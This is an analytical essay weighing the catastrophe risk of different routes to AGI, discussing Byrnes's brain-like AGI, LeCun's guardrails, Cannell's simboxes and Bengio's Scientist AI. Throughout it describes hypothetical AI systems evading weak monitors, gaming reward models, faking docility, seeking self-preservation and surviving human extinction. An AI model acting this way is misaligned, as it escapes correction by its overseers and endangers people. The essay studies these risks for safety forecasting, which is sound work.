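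Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about human feedback, because he identifies what makes it work now and explains why a brain-like learner would lack that feature. But his explanation is not an argument against control, which is meant to work whatever the system's goals are. Developers could run a brain-like learner of moderate ability in a sealed environment and monitor it constantly, as they could any other system. How much this would help depends on how long its ability stayed moderate.

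Byrnes is less pessimistic about alignment than some of his allies. He thinks programmers will get to choose an AGI's basic drives directly, and he guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, but he is trying to find out. If he or anyone else succeeded in time, the conditional risk would drop a lot. Anyone who gives a high figure for this route is therefore partly predicting that safety research will be too slow.

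### Learning after the tests

Testing an AI before release makes the most sense if the AI stays the same afterwards. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep changing its weights as it works. It would come up with ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them. A system that had good intentions when its developers tested it might later think of plans it never considered during the tests.

This is also a problem for proposals to have weaker, trusted AIs supervise stronger ones. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company, and a weaker AI checks one in every thousand of its decisions. The checker can't judge a single decision without knowing what the first AI learned in those six months, and learning it is nearly as much work as redoing the project. If the checker does learn it, it has changed too, so its developers have less reason to trust it.

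Belrose thinks online learning, meaning learning that continues during use, makes very little difference. Developers can test its effects by letting the system learn for a while in different environments. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or restore an earlier version. She accepts that online learning is less stable than the usual kind, but says the instability damages competence as well as alignment. In her view, Byrnes would need a specific reason to think it damages alignment more, and in ways that tests would miss.

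Belrose was replying to Byrnes's claim that experiments on such a system become open to question as soon as it reads the morning newspaper. That claim is too strong as stated, because developers could let a thousand copies learn for a month and find out a lot about what a month of learning does. But Byrnes does have the kind of specific reason she asks for. A system that discovers how to get away with something becomes more competent and less aligned at the same time, so its performance wouldn't suffer and nothing would prompt developers to restore the earlier version. We can only guess how often this would happen, because nobody has run Belrose's experiment on a brain-like system with near-human ability.

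### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card would provide enough computing power to train an AGI from scratch and to run it, with the AGI as capable and fast as a person. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a brain-like AGI would take about 2 × 10²². A single card might need many months for that, so he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

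The evidence for this is the human brain. The brain's learning algorithm has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution didn't have long to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks the algorithm runs mostly in the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Humans invented farming and rocket ships without any change to this design. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

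The brain proves that a general learner can need far less data than language models use, but the method that makes this possible may not be simple or run well on a graphics card. One commenter says several newer network designs match transformers without clearly beating them, and suspects that deep learning already has the core of what is needed. Another says graphics cards are fast at arithmetic but poor at moving information between distant parts of a network. He says matching the brain at this would take about 5,000 of them, a number he got from a chatbot and hadn't checked.

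A third commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much computing cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expects it to cost about $30,000 by 2030. The factor of 15 matters little for regulating AGI, because thousands of organisations could afford either amount. A requirement of 5,000 chips would matter more, since far fewer groups could meet it.

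If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only marginally. Stopping the discovery would be harder still, because people do this research by experimenting with toy models and publish it online. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it spreading, and courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

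Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are working on a more powerful replacement. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and describe their own work as more controllable or more interpretable. Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it this way, and that they generally believe it. In the race model, this would mean that a popular critique of language models speeds up the brain-like route as well as slowing the language-model route.

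AGI that needs little hardware could also survive more easily without humans. This would undermine the common reassurance that an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working because nobody would be left to run power stations and chip factories. If each AGI needs only one chip, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of them. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that all humans suddenly die, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It scavenges another chip and panel to run a second copy. A commenter objected that the power grid would fail within days, but after noticing the solar panel, he agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

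Greenblatt objects that even if one graphics card is eventually enough, the first version that works will be inefficient and will run on a huge cluster. He expects somebody to use such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The first AGI would then belong to a company with a large data centre, which a government can find. Byrnes answers that researchers make their algorithms efficient while they are still working on toy models, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result. That is plausible for a small laboratory, but less convincing for a company that already owns the data centre and could use it to get ahead.

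### From obscurity to superintelligence

The most disputed number is how much work separates the first brain-like system that anyone finds impressive from a superintelligence, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates the work would take zero to two years, and fifteen researchers could put in 30 person-years in two years. At the low end, a single training run would reach both points in the same week.

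His main reason is that language models have set the bar for "impressive" so high that a new method that wrote mediocre essays would attract no money and little attention. Language models also became useful quickly by absorbing what people already know, and he thinks they have trouble getting far beyond it. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Whatever got it to human level would probably get it past that level with a bit more engineering and training time. Its developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. If the developers got stuck, they could search 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's solution.

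None of this requires an AI that improves itself. Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort people or machines put in, divided by the difficulty of making further gains. *AI 2027* describes enormous effort overcoming steeply rising difficulty, while Byrnes expects ordinary effort to be enough because the difficulty will be low.

A jump like this would remove most opportunities to notice and fix problems. Byrnes expects no commercial release before superintelligence, since the research would be cheap and developers would rather improve the system than sell it, so the public would see no cause for alarm. Weaker brain-like AIs would be little help to safety researchers, because any that could do alignment research could much more easily invent a superintelligence. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy might slow things down, but by months at best.

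He doesn't think a few years of mediocre AGI would help much either, because the first superintelligence could outbid or crush such systems even if they were running everywhere. He says one step between today's world and that superintelligence would have to be big enough to give somebody overwhelming power.

Greenblatt doesn't see why a simple core should be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain how modern language models work, he says, yet it took years of research to get them this far. Another commenter adds that evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine something like 20 innovations. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take a long time.

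Byrnes answers that those halfway systems wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so they would come before his 30 person-years begin. This saves the estimate but makes it hard to test, because any partial success counts as not yet impressive. The estimate also gets easier to defend as language models improve, because if they can do nearly everything, a new kind of system has to be nearly superhuman before anyone notices it.

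In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that bears on Greenblatt's point about years of research. After looking into how language-model algorithms improved, he thinks the usual story of many small gains adding up over the years is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like learner wouldn't share. The estimate of 30 person-years therefore depends on the claim that brain-like AGI would need only a graphics card. If it turned out to need a large data centre, he would lose this reason for expecting quick progress.

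Some evidence comes from Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best, which looks like the kind of jump Byrnes has in mind. Greenblatt says a single run makes progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power if developers choose the right network size at each stage. That gain is about 5.5 standard deviations, or 2 to 4 for each tenfold increase in computing power.

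For AI in general, he expects an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing. A project that began on one graphics card would eventually need a very large data centre, unless the algorithm also improved.

Greenblatt estimates about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately holding AI back and that no larger group gets to powerful AI first. He says he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who disagree. This is not his probability for Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years, so someone could agree with the 3% and still expect the jump to take nine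 months.

Two of his other estimates come closer. He gives a 10% chance of a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance, which includes the 10%, of such a jump at any time before extreme superintelligence. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and he thinks language models are more likely than not to reach AGI first, so his probability of a jump given a brain-like AGI could well be higher. He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since people who expected gradual progress predicted that investment. He gives that evidence a weight of only about two to one, which wouldn't much change the view of someone as confident as Byrnes.

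Forecasters who agree about an AGI's likely goals can still reach very different conditional risks if they disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brain-like AGI has a 0.8 chance of being dangerously misaligned. If it is misaligned, people fail to prevent a catastrophe half the time when it arrives gradually and 95% of the time when it arrives suddenly. The risk is then 0.40 for a gradual arrival and 0.76 for a sudden one. Two forecasters could accept all these figures, but one who gives a sudden arrival a 20% chance gets a conditional risk of 0.47, while one who gives it 90% gets 0.72.

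### Systems that search

Byrnes's argument about goals applies almost unchanged to hybrid search-and-learning systems. An AGI built like AlphaZero or MuZero would not learn decency from human text, and somebody would have to write its reward function. Search may even make the problem worse, because a program that looks through thousands of plans is more likely to find a loophole its programmers overlooked. Byrnes mentions with regret that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is now working hard on more effective learning algorithms.

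The argument for a sudden arrival applies less well to hybrids. Byrnes infers the low computing requirement from the brain, and a large search through possible plans might take a great deal of computing. A hybrid also doesn't have to keep learning after its tests. Developers could freeze its network while it continues to search, which would restore some of the value of testing it. A forecaster can therefore accept everything Byrnes says about brain-like AGI and still give hybrids a lower conditional risk.

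Greenblatt thinks that if a MuZero-like approach did become dominant, developers would probably use language models as one of its parts. The system would then have some of the habits that language models learn from human text. How much safer those habits made it would depend on which part made the decisions. If a language model only suggested plans and a network trained on reward chose between them, the system's behavior would depend on what the second network had learned to favor.

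Greenblatt adds that when attention moved from systems like MuZero to language models, the trend in benchmark scores didn't break, so a change of method needn't bring a jump. This is fairly weak evidence because, as he also says, the MuZero approach never became very useful for the tasks people cared about. Language models therefore weren't replacing a method that was already good at those tasks.

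### Why building AGI from language models wouldn't avoid the danger

*Foom & Doom 2* gives three reasons why it wouldn't help to build AGI only from language models, even if the successor would be more dangerous.

First, Byrnes doesn't think language models can become AGI. That affects how likely this route to AGI is, but not how dangerous a language-model AGI would be. He has softened the claim a little. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), an interview with Liron Shapira for the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau". Chess engines haven't plateaued either, and they still can't do most of what people do. He now says language models will never match the brain in some abilities. He had never made a firm prediction, but supposed that their recent abilities would have surprised him.

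His second reason is that a language-model AGI would invent the brain-like kind, so humanity would face both dangers in the two-step formula. It would help if these AGIs were wiser than people and better at cooperating, but he doesn't particularly expect that. Leike's plan to have AI align its own successors depends on the AI being good enough at that one important job, and neither man has much evidence yet for his view.

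Byrnes considers the third reason the most important. If developers turned language models into AGI, he thinks they would probably do it by removing whatever keeps today's models from being badly misaligned. Training would rely more on reinforcement learning and less on human text, and the models would keep learning as they worked. This reason has the best evidence of the three, because the shift towards reinforcement learning is already under way. The shift also makes a language-model AGI more like a brain-like one, so it matters less which arrives first.

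Byrnes doesn't seem to think the gap is large. He has written that he would feel only "slightly less concerned" about existential risk if he believed language models were enough for transformative AI. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he reluctantly picked 90%, with "all sorts of caveats" about what the number means. Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025) had introduced him with the same figure.

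The 90% is a total, with no breakdown by route, but it does limit how low the risk from brain-like AGI can be. Suppose Byrnes gives brain-like AGI an 80% probability. Even if every other future ended in catastrophe, the conditional risk for brain-like AGI would have to be at least 87.5% for the total to reach 90%.

If "slightly less concerned" means a catastrophe risk of 0.80 for language models and 0.90 for brain-like AGI, moving 0.30 of probability from the first route to the second raises the total risk by only 0.03. The total falls if more than about 11% of that 0.30 goes to "no AGI within the window" instead. Byrnes might not assign that much to it over a 25-year window, since he guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. But a critic of language models who shared all his fears about the successor and expected it to take longer easily could.

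## The view that a successor would be safer

Many critics of language models worry less about what would replace them. Yann LeCun considers language models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, and is working on an alternative with built-in guardrails. Gary Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit facts and rules. Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and blogs about neuroscience and AI, wants to copy the brain's capacity for love. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposes an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own.

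A design can be safe as its inventor describes it and still be dangerous as somebody else builds it. If q is the chance that the builders follow the proposal, then

conditional risk = q × (risk if built as proposed) + (1 − q) × (risk if built otherwise)

Suppose a new design has a risk of 0.05 as proposed and 0.50 otherwise. If the language-model route has a risk of 0.30, the new design is safer only when q is above 44%. If the language-model risk is 0.15, q has to be above 78%. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source.) The advocates write much more about the risk of the design as proposed than about q.

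### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that learns how the world works and uses what it has learned to plan. A world model predicts the outcome of each action the system might take. A cost module scores each predicted outcome, and a planner looks for the actions with the lowest total score.

Programmers write one part of that cost, the *intrinsic cost*, which LeCun compares to pain and pleasure. The system can't change this part by learning. A second part, the critic, learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost a situation will lead to later.

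A kitchen robot carrying a knife could cross the room directly in 10 seconds, passing close to a child, or go the long way round in 25. If the penalty is 1 for each second and 1,000 for carrying a blade near a person, the direct path totals 1,010 and the long one 25, so the robot goes round. It doesn't need practice in that kitchen, as long as it recognises the knife and the child.

LeCun describes systems with built-in guardrails as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase in the slides of LeCun (2024) and in the Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Fine-tuning makes a language model less likely to produce a harmful answer, while a guardrail would apply to every plan the system considers. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the remaining danger to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have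 made safe.

Byrnes makes the most detailed criticism in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to kind, controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that minimises hunger has a reason to secure its own electricity supply in case people stop charging it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to avoid depending on people.

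Leaving those three out wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes thinks a capable system probably needs curiosity to work at all, and that even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, which may well be true, but Byrnes's argument starts from a system's goals, and LeCun's design can't plan without goals.

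The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each moment on five questions, including whether nearby humans are joyful, whether anyone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The robot could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they thanked it for continuing the supply.

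Byrnes argues that the robot might do this because the frozen network and the critic both have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training data. As in any system that searches, the planner makes both problems worse by finding plans that mistakenly score well. Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful plan in 10,000, its mistakes are independent, and every harmful plan it misses scores better than the best safe plan. A planner that considers 10 harmful plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one that gets through. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 harmful plans and to over 99.9% with 100,000. A planner that searches more widely therefore needs a more reliable guardrail.

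One obvious fix is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but says the simplest versions would severely impair the system's ability to learn and do research, which is most of the reason for building it.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably take its input from the world model's internal description of a scene, not from raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the first problem smaller, but people would then have to rate these internal descriptions, which they may not understand. The descriptions would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. A later comment suggested training separate networks to translate the descriptions into text and making the world model learn more slowly, perhaps so slowly that its high-level concepts hardly changed over five years.

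That might work, but it's hard to imagine a company accepting it. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes further changes to the architecture. It concedes that the problem of plans that exploit the critic's mistakes is unsolved even in humans, and recommends relying more on scientific models and less on intuition.

LeCun's design has an advantage that Byrnes relies on in his own work. Engineers know which part of the system is the world model and which part estimates value, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers, and they can intervene in one without touching the other. This gives LeCun a good place to put safety features, but he hasn't said what they are. Engineers could probably list the hazards for a kitchen robot, but nobody has such a list for a system that invents technology.

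Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, so a version of the design may well get built. Byrnes thinks researchers should halt work on the other parts until they know how to write the cost function. If they carry on, the world model and planner could be ready years before anybody knows how to make the system care about people. In that case, the forecaster should use something close to the risk for a brain-like learner, however risky the finished proposal would be.

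### Rules that people can read

In the kind of hybrid Marcus favours, a neural network might turn images and speech into statements such as "the patient is a child", and a symbolic program would use written rules to draw conclusions from those statements. The argument that this would be safer is that people can check the symbolic part in ways that don't work for a large network.

Suppose a hospital's symbolic system has a rule that no child receives more than 10 milligrams of some drug. Software can prove that no combination of the system's rules will order 11 milligrams for a patient recorded as a child, whereas testing a neural network covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Doctors can also look up the facts and rules behind any order. If a symbolic planner's plan included stopping the staff from switching it off, somebody could find that step before the system acted.

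But the proof applies only to patients the network has recorded as children. Nobody can prove that the network always records this correctly, because nobody has a formal definition of how a child looks to a camera. If the network gets each fact right 99.9% of the time and a plan depends on 200 independent facts, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong, however good the rules are.

A rule against causing harm would run into LeCun's problem, because somebody has to define harm. Legibility has limits too. People can't write down everything an AGI would need to know, so it would have to learn most of its symbols and rules itself. An inspector might then face millions of statements containing terms the machine invented.

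The hybrid as proposed should still be somewhat safer than a network alone, because inspectors can read at least part of it. It is less certain that the version a company built would be safer, because the company would be tempted to let the network ignore the rules if that improved performance. A forecaster should check whether the rules can block the network's decisions or only influence them.

In 2023 Marcus called the threat of human extinction "overblown" and wanted more attention on nearer dangers, according to TRENDS MENA's *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. In May of that year, he had told a US Senate hearing that AI needed a national or international agency to govern it.

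His remark was about AI in general, so it doesn't show that he considers hybrids especially safe. Suppose someone with a similar view puts the total risk at 2% and gives hybrids an even chance of being the first AGI. Their estimate of the risk if a hybrid comes first then can't be above 4%. It might be that low because they trust the rules, or because they doubt that any AI could kill everyone. Only the first reason favours hybrids over language models.

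### Machines as good as people

Cannell starts from the same view of the brain as Byrnes but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. He thinks AGI will resemble the brain because the brain is close to the limits of physical efficiency and deep learning has repeatedly converged on methods the brain uses. He also expects AGI to learn from human language and culture. If it ends up very similar to an uploaded human mind, he argues, people need to align it only about as well as humans are aligned.

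Cannell sets out his plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". *Empowerment* means having many options in the future. The agent starts out selfish because seeking knowledge and options gets it to learn. To predict the people and agents around it, it has to learn what they want. Its builders then connect this learned model to the agent's own goals, so that by the end of its upbringing it acts for other people.

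The difficult step is finding the right part of the network to connect, because learning could have put it anywhere. Cannell thinks the brain uses crude inborn detectors for this. The human brainstem, for example, may respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which is usually a face. A learned circuit that tends to fire at the same moments probably represents faces, and the brain can link it to the detector. Cannell calls this *correlation-guided proxy matching*. Engineers could go further by locating the circuit that represents what other agents want in one trained system and using it as the detector in the next.

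Cannell would test the results in *simboxes*, closed simulations whose inhabitants don't know they are in one. The worlds would have magic in place of technology, and the agents would never come across the idea of a computer. Human judges would watch the agents, inspect their thoughts and score them. The agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the final test, the winning agent could either give up its own life to bring all the others back, or keep permanent power and leave them dead. Cannell also worries about the agents' religions, since an agent that expected judgement after death would have a selfish reason to behave well.

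Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's answers, shows that he and Cannell agree on a surprising amount. Both think the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, and both want to understand human social instincts well enough to program them. Byrnes also calls simbox testing an excellent idea.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much we can infer about a mind from its learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks the same brain-like algorithm could produce wildly different desires under different reward functions, and that by default people will choose rewards unlike any human's. Cannell thinks all intelligent systems need much the same basic goals, so they differ mainly in what they learn from. Byrnes seems right that a similar algorithm doesn't guarantee similar desires, since a psychopath's brain also runs the human learning algorithm.

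Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how hard the social instincts will be to copy. Byrnes guesses that there are about 30 inborn reactions, and he guesses that Cannell expects about five. Byrnes finds the existing neuroscience of morality mostly useless for copying them, while Cannell expects it to help about as much as neuroscience has helped deep learning.

An agent that passes a simbox test without having heard of computers may change when it learns that it is running on one, and Byrnes considers that change dangerous and hard to reason about. Cannell answers that people born 2,000 years apart are about equally well aligned despite everything that has changed. That comparison covers a change in surroundings, but no human has ever learned that they could make a thousand copies of themselves. Byrnes would use simboxes to check a theory of why an agent should be safe, and is wary of using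 them to tinker with agents until one passes.

Byrnes also objected to empowerment as a goal. An AGI that always aimed to give humanity more options later might never let people use them up on things they enjoy, and might even remove their desire to do so. Cannell replied that the goal could have a date, such as maximising human empowerment in 2048, after which people could do as they liked. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that particular problem.

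The amount of hardware AGI needs affects how many tests people could run. Cannell expects early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, while Byrnes expects about one. If Cannell is right, fewer groups could build AGI and there would probably be more time for testing. But he also says such a cluster could run 100 to 1,000 agents only if they shared most of their skills and memories. A flaw in one agent's values would then probably appear in all of them, which is worse than a few bad people in a varied population.

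Even complete success would not guarantee safety, because humans aren't reliably safe. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) admit that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated. An AGI also might not live among others of roughly equal power, as people do. They therefore recommend copying selected properties of the brain, such as perception that is hard to fool and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out the rest.

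They assess seven proposals, ranging from simulating whole brains in biological detail to fine-tuning AI systems on brain recordings. They expect the detailed simulations to take many years. Another proposal is to work out the brain's reward functions, which is close to what Byrnes says is missing. Several proposals could improve existing networks, so a forecaster who finds the roadmap promising might lower the conditional risk for language models as well.

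Mineault and colleagues warn that some of this research could increase the danger, and prefer projects that improve safety without adding much capability. The distinction matters for q because a laboratory that had learned how the cortex learns could build a powerful system before anyone understood compassion. Cannell's proposal would make the brain-like route much safer than Byrnes expects, but only if the altruism works before the intelligence is ready and developers include it.

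### An AI that only explains

LeCun's system and Cannell's both act on the world, so both need good goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to leave the goals out. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an *inference machine*, a network that uses the theories to answer questions. It gives each answer a probability:

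P(answer) = the sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the question and the theory)

The system considers several theories, whereas an ordinary model might settle on the best one. This would matter most when the system acts as a guardrail, estimating whether another AI's plan would do harm. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance that the plan causes a disaster, while a second has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 40% chance. A system that used only the leading theory would report 0.1%. Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4.1%, which ought to be enough to block the plan.

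The Scientist AI's training is also meant to separate what is true from what people say. A language model learns to predict what people write. The Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why somebody wrote a sentence, treating the sentence's truth as one possible cause alongside the writer's motives.

Bengio and colleagues take several precautions to keep the system from becoming an agent. It trains on a fixed dataset, gets no reward for anything that happens in the world, and keeps no running memory of its dealings with people. Its predictions can still influence events, as an election forecast might, so users can ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power should make the system safer, because its training problem has a single correct solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They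 expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous.

That guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. With finite computing, the system can miss a good theory, and Bengio and colleagues say that only trying every theory would rule this out. If the guardrail in the example had never found the second theory, it would have reported 0.1% and let the plan through. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, which helps more with known dangers than with new ones.

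They also admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do next to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. Somebody could automate that loop in an afternoon. They rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this, but acknowledge the financial incentive to build agents, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion.

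Suppose the Scientist AI has a conditional risk of 0.02 if nobody turns it into an agent and 0.50 if somebody does. With a 40% chance of that happening, its conditional risk is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.212. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case where somebody ignores the proposal and turns it into an agent. Even if its developers prevent it from acting, a rival may build an agent. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits without agents. That hope is reasonable for science and medicine, where people can act on the answers, but weaker for war and business, where a machine that acts by itself may win because it is faster.

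The Scientist AI might reduce risk most as a guardrail on AGI built by another route. If the language-model route has a risk of 0.30, and there is a 50% chance that the developers of the first AGI use a guardrail that prevents 80% of catastrophes, the risk falls to 0.18, even if the Scientist AI has no chance of being the first AGI. A forecaster who counts the Scientist AI only as a separate route would miss this reduction.

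### Evolution and other methods without gradients

Hardly anyone has written about the conditional risk of AGI from evolutionary search or other non-gradient methods, probably because few people expect them to produce AGI first. Byrnes, for instance, calls an algorithm that repeats animal evolution wildly impractical. The arguments about other routes still support some guesses.

Humans are the main example of evolution producing intelligence, and the example isn't very reassuring. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, but people pursue food and status, follow their curiosity, and often choose not to have children. Cannell is more optimistic because most people still reproduce and many love each other. But evolution got that result by discarding failures over a huge number of generations, and with AGI, people might not survive the first serious failure.

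An artificial version would have some of the same problems. If agents have to survive in order to reproduce, selection directly rewards self-preservation, which in other designs appears only as a means to some other goal. Breeders could select for docility, as they have with dogs, but the scoring program would have the same trouble as human raters in telling a docile agent from one that was pretending. Belrose's argument that developers can adjust a network directly would also be weaker for designs that gradient descent can't train.

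On the other hand, evolutionary search needs so much computing that a government could probably detect it. It would also be likely to produce many weak agents that researchers could study before any strong ones appeared. Purely symbolic systems seem safer because people can read them, though the limits on Marcus's hybrids also apply here. These considerations don't narrow the estimate much, and a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for evolved AGI would be defensible.

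The width of that range has little effect on most forecasters' totals. If they give evolved AGI a probability of 2%, it contributes between 0.002 and 0.018 to the total risk. The effect is much larger for someone who thinks gradient training can never produce AGI and that evolution will. If they move 0.30 of probability from language models, with a risk of 0.15, to evolved AGI, their total could fall by up to 0.015 or rise by up to 0.225.

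## How likely each route is

Most forecasters' total risk estimates depend mainly on the probabilities they give to reaching AGI through language models and through whatever might replace them. Few estimates of these probabilities have been published, and each uses its own deadline and definition of a language model.

### Estimates from individual researchers

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in his 2025 comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that, if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will have been the key method. He counts models that start from text prediction and then get heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks as language models, so the 65% covers both the imitative version of this route and the more dangerous one. He says he hasn't considered the number very carefully, but finds it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

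To get a route probability, a forecaster has to multiply the 65% by the chance that AGI arrives before 2035. The Information reported that traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, thought AGI was about equally likely to come before or after 2036. If the chance of AGI before 2035 is therefore roughly 50%, the probability is 0.325 for language models, 0.175 for all other routes together, and 0.50 for no AGI within the window. Using Greenblatt's outer limits, the probability for language models ranges from 0.15 to 0.45. He was also thinking of AI that can fully automate AI research, which might arrive before AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

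The 65% doesn't apply to a longer window. One commenter who replied to Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, about when developers run out of easily available text. If language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, the commenter would take it as strong evidence that AGI needs a new method. On this view, the later AGI arrives, the less likely it is to be a language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is another 0.25 chance of AGI between 2035 and 2050, and language models account for only 30% of it. Their route probability by 2050 is then 0.325 + 0.075, or 0.40, which is 53% of the total chance of AGI.

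Greenblatt also estimates a roughly 30% chance that people reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models. If this estimate has the same 2035 condition as the 65%, then in more than half of the cases where a language model becomes the first AGI, either another method produces superintelligence or nobody does. The two-step formula therefore matters even to someone who thinks language models are the most likely route to AGI.

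Byrnes didn't say how sure he was that the successor to language models would take 5 to 25 years, but a 2025 online argument gives a hint about the early end of that range. A sceptic who, like Byrnes, rejects language models as a path to AGI had called it extremely unlikely that a new method could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes thought a figure like 0.1% was far too confident, but said he wouldn't have objected to "under 20%".

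Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave about a 20% chance of AGI over the following decade if current progress fizzled, because computing had recently become cheap enough for many groups to run experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's learning. The person arguing the other side saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years. They argued that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, and that evolution used vastly more computation than one lifetime. The commenter agreed that both comparisons deserve some weight, but had already allowed for them in the 20% estimate.

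Critics who are building the alternatives mostly give dates. LeCun said in a 2024 interview that his research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much longer, though he has also spoken of "several years". He has told people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of AGI and promises it within ten years. Richard Sutton gave a 25% chance that we would "understand intelligence" by 2030, which may not mean being able to build it. The Information reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that in 5 to 20 years an AI will be able to learn new knowledge as well as a person can. People who lead research programmes have to believe in them, so these dates are partly goals. They are also hard to use in a forecast, because a date for success gives little information about the chance of failure.

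### The AAAI survey

People who doubt that language models will lead to AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds were mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder covered the survey in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

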